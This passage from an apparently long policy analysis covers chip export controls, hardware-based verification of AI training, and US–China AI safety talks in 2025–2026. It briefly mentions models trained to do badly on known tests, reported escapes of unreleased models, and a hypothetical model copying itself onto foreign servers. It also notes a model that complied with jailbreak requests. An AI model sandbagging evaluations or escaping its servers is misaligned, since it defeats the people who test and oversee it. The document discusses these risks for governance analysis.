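Inspectors can check things that a signal cannot. They can match serial numbers, talk to staff and look at who is using the machines. They do not have to examine every chip. If 2% of the chips in a data centre are missing and inspectors choose 100 serial numbers at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

The calculation assumes that the owner cannot borrow replacement chips before the visit or steer inspectors to the racks that still hold the original ones. Short notice and a random choice of chips therefore matter more than a large team. Inspections can be done with existing technology, but they need trained people and the host government's consent. China would be unlikely to let American officials inspect its data centres, although it has tolerated unusual access to one company, ZTE, under that company's settlement.

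Workload attestation is meant to show what chips have computed, which location checks and chip counts cannot do. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it has run, and an outsider can check the signature. Nvidia's recent chips can already prove that they are genuine and running approved basic software, a feature that customers use to protect confidential data, but this falls far short of proving how someone trained a model.

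In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI training a developer has done. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would later pick a few fingerprints, ask for the matching part of the record, and repeat that part of the training to see whether it produced the same fingerprint. A developer that had run a secret training job, or lied about a job's size, would have fingerprints that its record could not account for.

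The scheme would need secure logging on the chips, a way to repeat calculations that do not always give exactly the same result, and a trusted place to repeat them without exposing the developer's secrets. No leading developer is publicly known to have submitted a frontier training run to such a check. Governments could perhaps have working location checks within a year or two, but full attestation of training seems much further off.

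Even a perfect record of training would not show that a developer had tested the model well. A company in Abu Dhabi could pass every location check, let inspectors count its chips and prove how large its training run was, and still release the model without testing whether it helps people make a biological weapon. The checks would show that the company had not resold its chips or hidden a training run, which is useful to know but mostly about security.

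Attestation could help check compliance more directly if chips signed a record of the safety tests. The record might include the tested model's fingerprint, the questions it answered, and its score. A regulator could then compare that fingerprint with the released model's, which would expose a company that skipped the tests or tested a safer version.

Hardware could help human evaluators by proving that they had examined the right model, but it could not show whether their tests were any good. A developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, or use simple prompts when a determined attacker would use better ones. Experts would still have to choose the tests, keep some of them secret and try to get the model to misbehave, which requires access to the model more than to the chips.

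A supplier country can therefore verify a modest safety condition more easily than a demanding one. It could ask a developer to give outside evaluators access to a model before release, and could check fairly easily whether the developer had done so. It would still have to rely on judgement to decide whether the developer had trained the model carefully, as the British inspectors found with Huawei's software.

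### Whether built-in checks drive buyers away

Chip makers object that foreign customers will not buy hardware that sends information to the United States. China's internet regulator raised this concern, sincerely or not, when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. Nvidia replied in August 2025 that its chips had no "kill switches" and should never have them, because hackers could exploit any built-in control. It cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting officials listen in. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the next year, few people wanted it, and the government abandoned it.

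The comparison to the Clipper chip is a fair warning about giving a government hidden access. But buyers could ignore the Clipper chip because they could use ordinary encryption software instead. A company that wants to train a large model has no easy alternative to Nvidia, and a signal that shows only which country a chip is in should harm an honest buyer far less than losing the chips would.

Honest buyers might even benefit from checks on where chips are. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company that could prove its chips had never left the country would have a better case for a licence than one with only a signed form.

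Chinese officials would treat location checks as further proof that American chips are unsafe and would have another reason to favour Huawei. The United States would lose little leverage as a result if it did not intend to sell China its best chips anyway. China's reaction would matter more to anyone hoping to offer it chips in exchange for safety commitments, because such a deal would require China to accept the checks it trusts least.

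Buyers will also resist checks more strongly the more they reveal. Many might accept a signal that reports which country a chip is in, fewer a log of their training runs, and fewer still a device that lets a foreign government stop their machines. Gomes's proposal to require several parties to approve any remote restriction would reduce the fear of a foreign shutdown, but it would not remove the risk of hacking. A location check doesn't require the ability to switch a chip off, and legislators could forbid chip makers from combining the two. But the least intrusive check also provides the least information about how a developer builds and tests its models, which limits its use for a safety standard.

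## Chips and the US–China safety talks of 2025 and 2026

China can refuse American chips and the checks that come with them, and it also has leverage over the United States. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, disk drives and chipmaking machines. In 2025 it used this position to make the United States suspend a new export rule. President Trump and President Xi then met three times in 2026 and discussed AI safety each time. Those meetings come closest to testing whether control of chips helps the United States get safety commitments from China.

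### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

On September 30, 2025, BIS tried to close a gap in the Entity List that often let a listed Chinese company keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. According to the Federal Register notice, the affiliates rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The rule added their stakes together, so it covered a company in which two listed companies each held 30%.

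Beijing responded on October 9 by greatly widening its controls on rare earths, some of which it had restricted since April in reply to US tariffs. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence for many products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, even if they made and sold those products outside China. This was Beijing's version of the US foreign direct product rule, and it could have affected ASML and TSMC as well as American firms.

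Both governments backed down within weeks. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for rare earths and several other metals. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. The *Fact Sheet* did not list US limits on AI chips among the concessions.

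The affiliates rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed its return by two months. China extended the suspension of its new rare-earth controls to the same day in January, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China also extended two other suspensions, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

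| Measure | Introduced | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on affiliates of listed companies | September 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | January 10, 2027 |
| China's controls on exports to 16 US entities | April 2025 | Early January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | January 27, 2027 |

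China seems to have kept more of its leverage than the 2025 announcement implied. A government that licenses shipments one by one can restrict supply without announcing a ban. The White House said the general licences effectively removed every such control imposed since 2023. Yet in May 2026 Chinese rare-earth exports were still about 50% below their earlier level, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. That month China again promised to address American shortages, this time of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.

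The American concession is harder to measure. BIS estimated that suspending the affiliates rule would save companies only 245 licence applications in a year. But many suppliers would probably have stopped selling to the affected companies instead of applying, so counting applications could greatly understate the rule's effect.

Clayton and colleagues' model of economic pressure leaves out retaliation, but a crude version is easy to add. Suppose an American threat succeeds with probability p and brings a gain G, and that if it fails, China retaliates at a cost R. The threat is worth making only if

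p × G > (1 − p) × R

Sanctions against hostile countries succeeded 18% of the time in Hufbauer's data. At that rate, a threat makes sense only if the gain is more than about 4.6 times the damage from retaliation. A shortage of magnets that stops American car factories would do a lot of damage, so Washington would have to value Chinese safety tests very highly to take the risk. The formula may make a threat look better than it is, because in 2025 China retaliated within ten days of a rule that made no demand.

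China's leverage may not last either, because the United States is funding alternatives to Chinese supply, for example through the Defense Department's 2025 investment in the rare-earth producer MP Materials. But for now, each side can hurt the other badly enough that neither has carried out its largest threats for long.

### Beijing in May: chips on offer, nothing signed on AI

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Shortly before the leaders met, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The total could reach about 750,000 chips, not far short of the roughly one million that SemiAnalysis's estimate implies China obtained illegally. Washington issued the licences under the January rule, which did not require safety tests of models.

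On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on AI guardrails. Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Officials were considering a regular dialogue on AI risk, but the governments signed nothing and set no dates. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion a year of farm goods and does not mention AI. The leaders created a Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that term as excluding AI, advanced chips and export controls.

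None of the H200s had shipped by the end of the visit. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had recently testified that Chinese policy was an obstacle to sales, according to a Washington Times opinion article that favours selling the chips. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the chips were still not shipping in mid-September.

The United States had therefore offered a large number of chips and received no safety commitment, but it is not known to have asked for one.

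### Washington in September: a channel for incidents

By September, the escapes of unreleased models and AI executives' calls for slower development had changed the mood in the United States. The weekend before Xi's state visit, trade negotiators from both countries discussed AI for the first time in their talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

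The same round of trade talks dealt with extending the 2025 truce. AI safety and export controls were thus on one agenda, and China's commerce ministry was involved in both. Neither government has said that progress on one depended on the other.

On September 24, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", a position he said China shared (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In his opening remarks that day, however, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI stayed "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

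The United States and China did agree on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that treasury secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for the channel in the preparatory talks. The two countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence.

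Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained what counts as an incident or what each side would tell the other. If a model at a Chinese laboratory copied itself onto servers in another country, a strict agreement would require Beijing to report this within hours and say which systems the model had reached. The channel as announced would let Beijing treat the escape as an internal matter and say nothing, and Washington could do the same if the laboratory were American.

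The summit's trade promises were more specific, with China agreeing to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Even so, analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Neither government is known to have made any offer or threat about chips to secure the channel.

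### Shenzhen in November: vague guardrails and tighter controls

On November 16, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier summits, so the timing looked like an attempt to put pressure on China.

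American politics may explain the rule better. The Commerce Department, already under attack for lax enforcement, stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. If Washington meant the rule as a bargaining move, it set no terms that Beijing could meet to have it withdrawn.

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. They had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

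Bessent described a second understanding the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These rules differ, since a ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or only switching the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

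In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow, but it is clear what it forbids.

China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and repeats that AI must remain under human control. Beijing may have agreed to more than it published, but the public evidence for the two most specific outcomes comes from Trump and his treasury secretary.

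During the trip, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed international AI regulation that might hold the technology back, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

China did not get better access to chips in return for anything it said about safety. Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. The two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the suspensions of the affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls expire.

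### Why China came to the talks

Chip pressure might have helped. The trade negotiators who discussed AI in September were also trying to preserve the truce over export controls, and China had an interest in keeping those negotiations friendly. The talks also produced slightly more in September and November, after the chip offer had stalled, than in May, when it was new. Advocates of threats could cite this as weak evidence, but three meetings are far too few to separate the effect of chips from everything else that happened in those six months.

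The two sides' requests are better evidence. If leverage had worked, China should have given up something it wanted to keep. Instead, Xi called for safety cooperation in September and November, while Trump resisted limits. Between the two summits, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi proposed that the countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The United States did not need chips to get China to talk. It might need them to get inspections or a slowdown, as Goldstein and Salib suggest, but it has not offered chips in exchange for either.

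Fear of accidents explains more of what the two sides agreed than access to chips does. A channel for reporting incidents helps both countries whether or not China can buy H200 chips, because a model that escapes from an American laboratory could attack Chinese computers. The week of the Washington summit, OpenAI called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about threats and vulnerabilities. The military understanding has a similar purpose, since neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake.

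Fear also has limits as a motive for cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who helped write one of the proposals for certifying countries, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing. She thought this made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". A channel and a vague principle require almost no sacrifice from either government, so even mild fear would be enough to produce them.

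Chip controls may also have made Beijing doubt that Americans are sincere about safety. Chinese officials and experts often describe American calls for a slowdown as containment. In October 2023, one day after the United States extended its chip controls, Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed "unilateral coercive measures" disrupting the AI supply chain. Beijing thus treats access to technology as part of AI governance. If Washington offered chips in exchange for safety commitments, Chinese officials might think it was demanding concessions for access it should never have restricted.

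Despite this distrust, Xi met Trump three days after the remote access rule came out and asked for more coordination on AI. Distrust could still explain why the talks have stayed so shallow. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes two governments that each see the other as the problem. That would make it hard for either to share details about its most capable models. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated China's preference for the United Nations as the main forum. Distrust could explain this preference too, but a simpler explanation is that China expects more support there than in a group run by Washington.

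Fear of accidents therefore seems to best explain why the talks happened, and distrust over chips is a plausible reason they achieved so little. But Trump's dislike of AI rules would probably have kept the agreements vague even if the United States had never restricted chip exports.

### China's own safety rules

China's domestic rules are another way to judge what motivates Beijing, since it began regulating AI before the United States restricted its access to chips. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, seven months before the first big US controls. Rules for public chatbots followed in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator.

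A technical standard from early 2024 describes the assessment. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and puts a sample of 1,000 to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

China therefore already requires testing before release, unlike the United States. But the first group of risks on the list is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be able to help a skilled user design a weapon. This may partly explain why a DeepSeek model that was legal in China complied with nearly all the malicious requests in the American government's jailbreak test.

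The timing and content of these rules suggest that China adopted them for domestic reasons. The Communist Party wants to control what chatbots tell the public, which gave it a reason to regulate them without foreign pressure.

Chinese policy on catastrophic risks is newer and mostly voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. A government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI or use it to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but sets no tests for them.

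Foreign ideas probably influenced this second group of policies more than foreign pressure did. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, about two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls, and Chinese and Western scientists have worked together on AI risks for years. Beijing will evidently adopt safety rules that suit its purposes even if no one uses chips to demand them.

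China might be more likely to accept a demand that built on those rules than a demand to admit foreign inspectors. Washington could ask Beijing to add tests for biological and cyberattack abilities to the assessment chatbots already have to pass. Chinese officials could present the change as their own policy, and it would place little extra burden on developers. Outsiders could check part of the result, because many Chinese developers publish model weights that anyone can download and test. They could not check the models that Chinese laboratories keep private this way.
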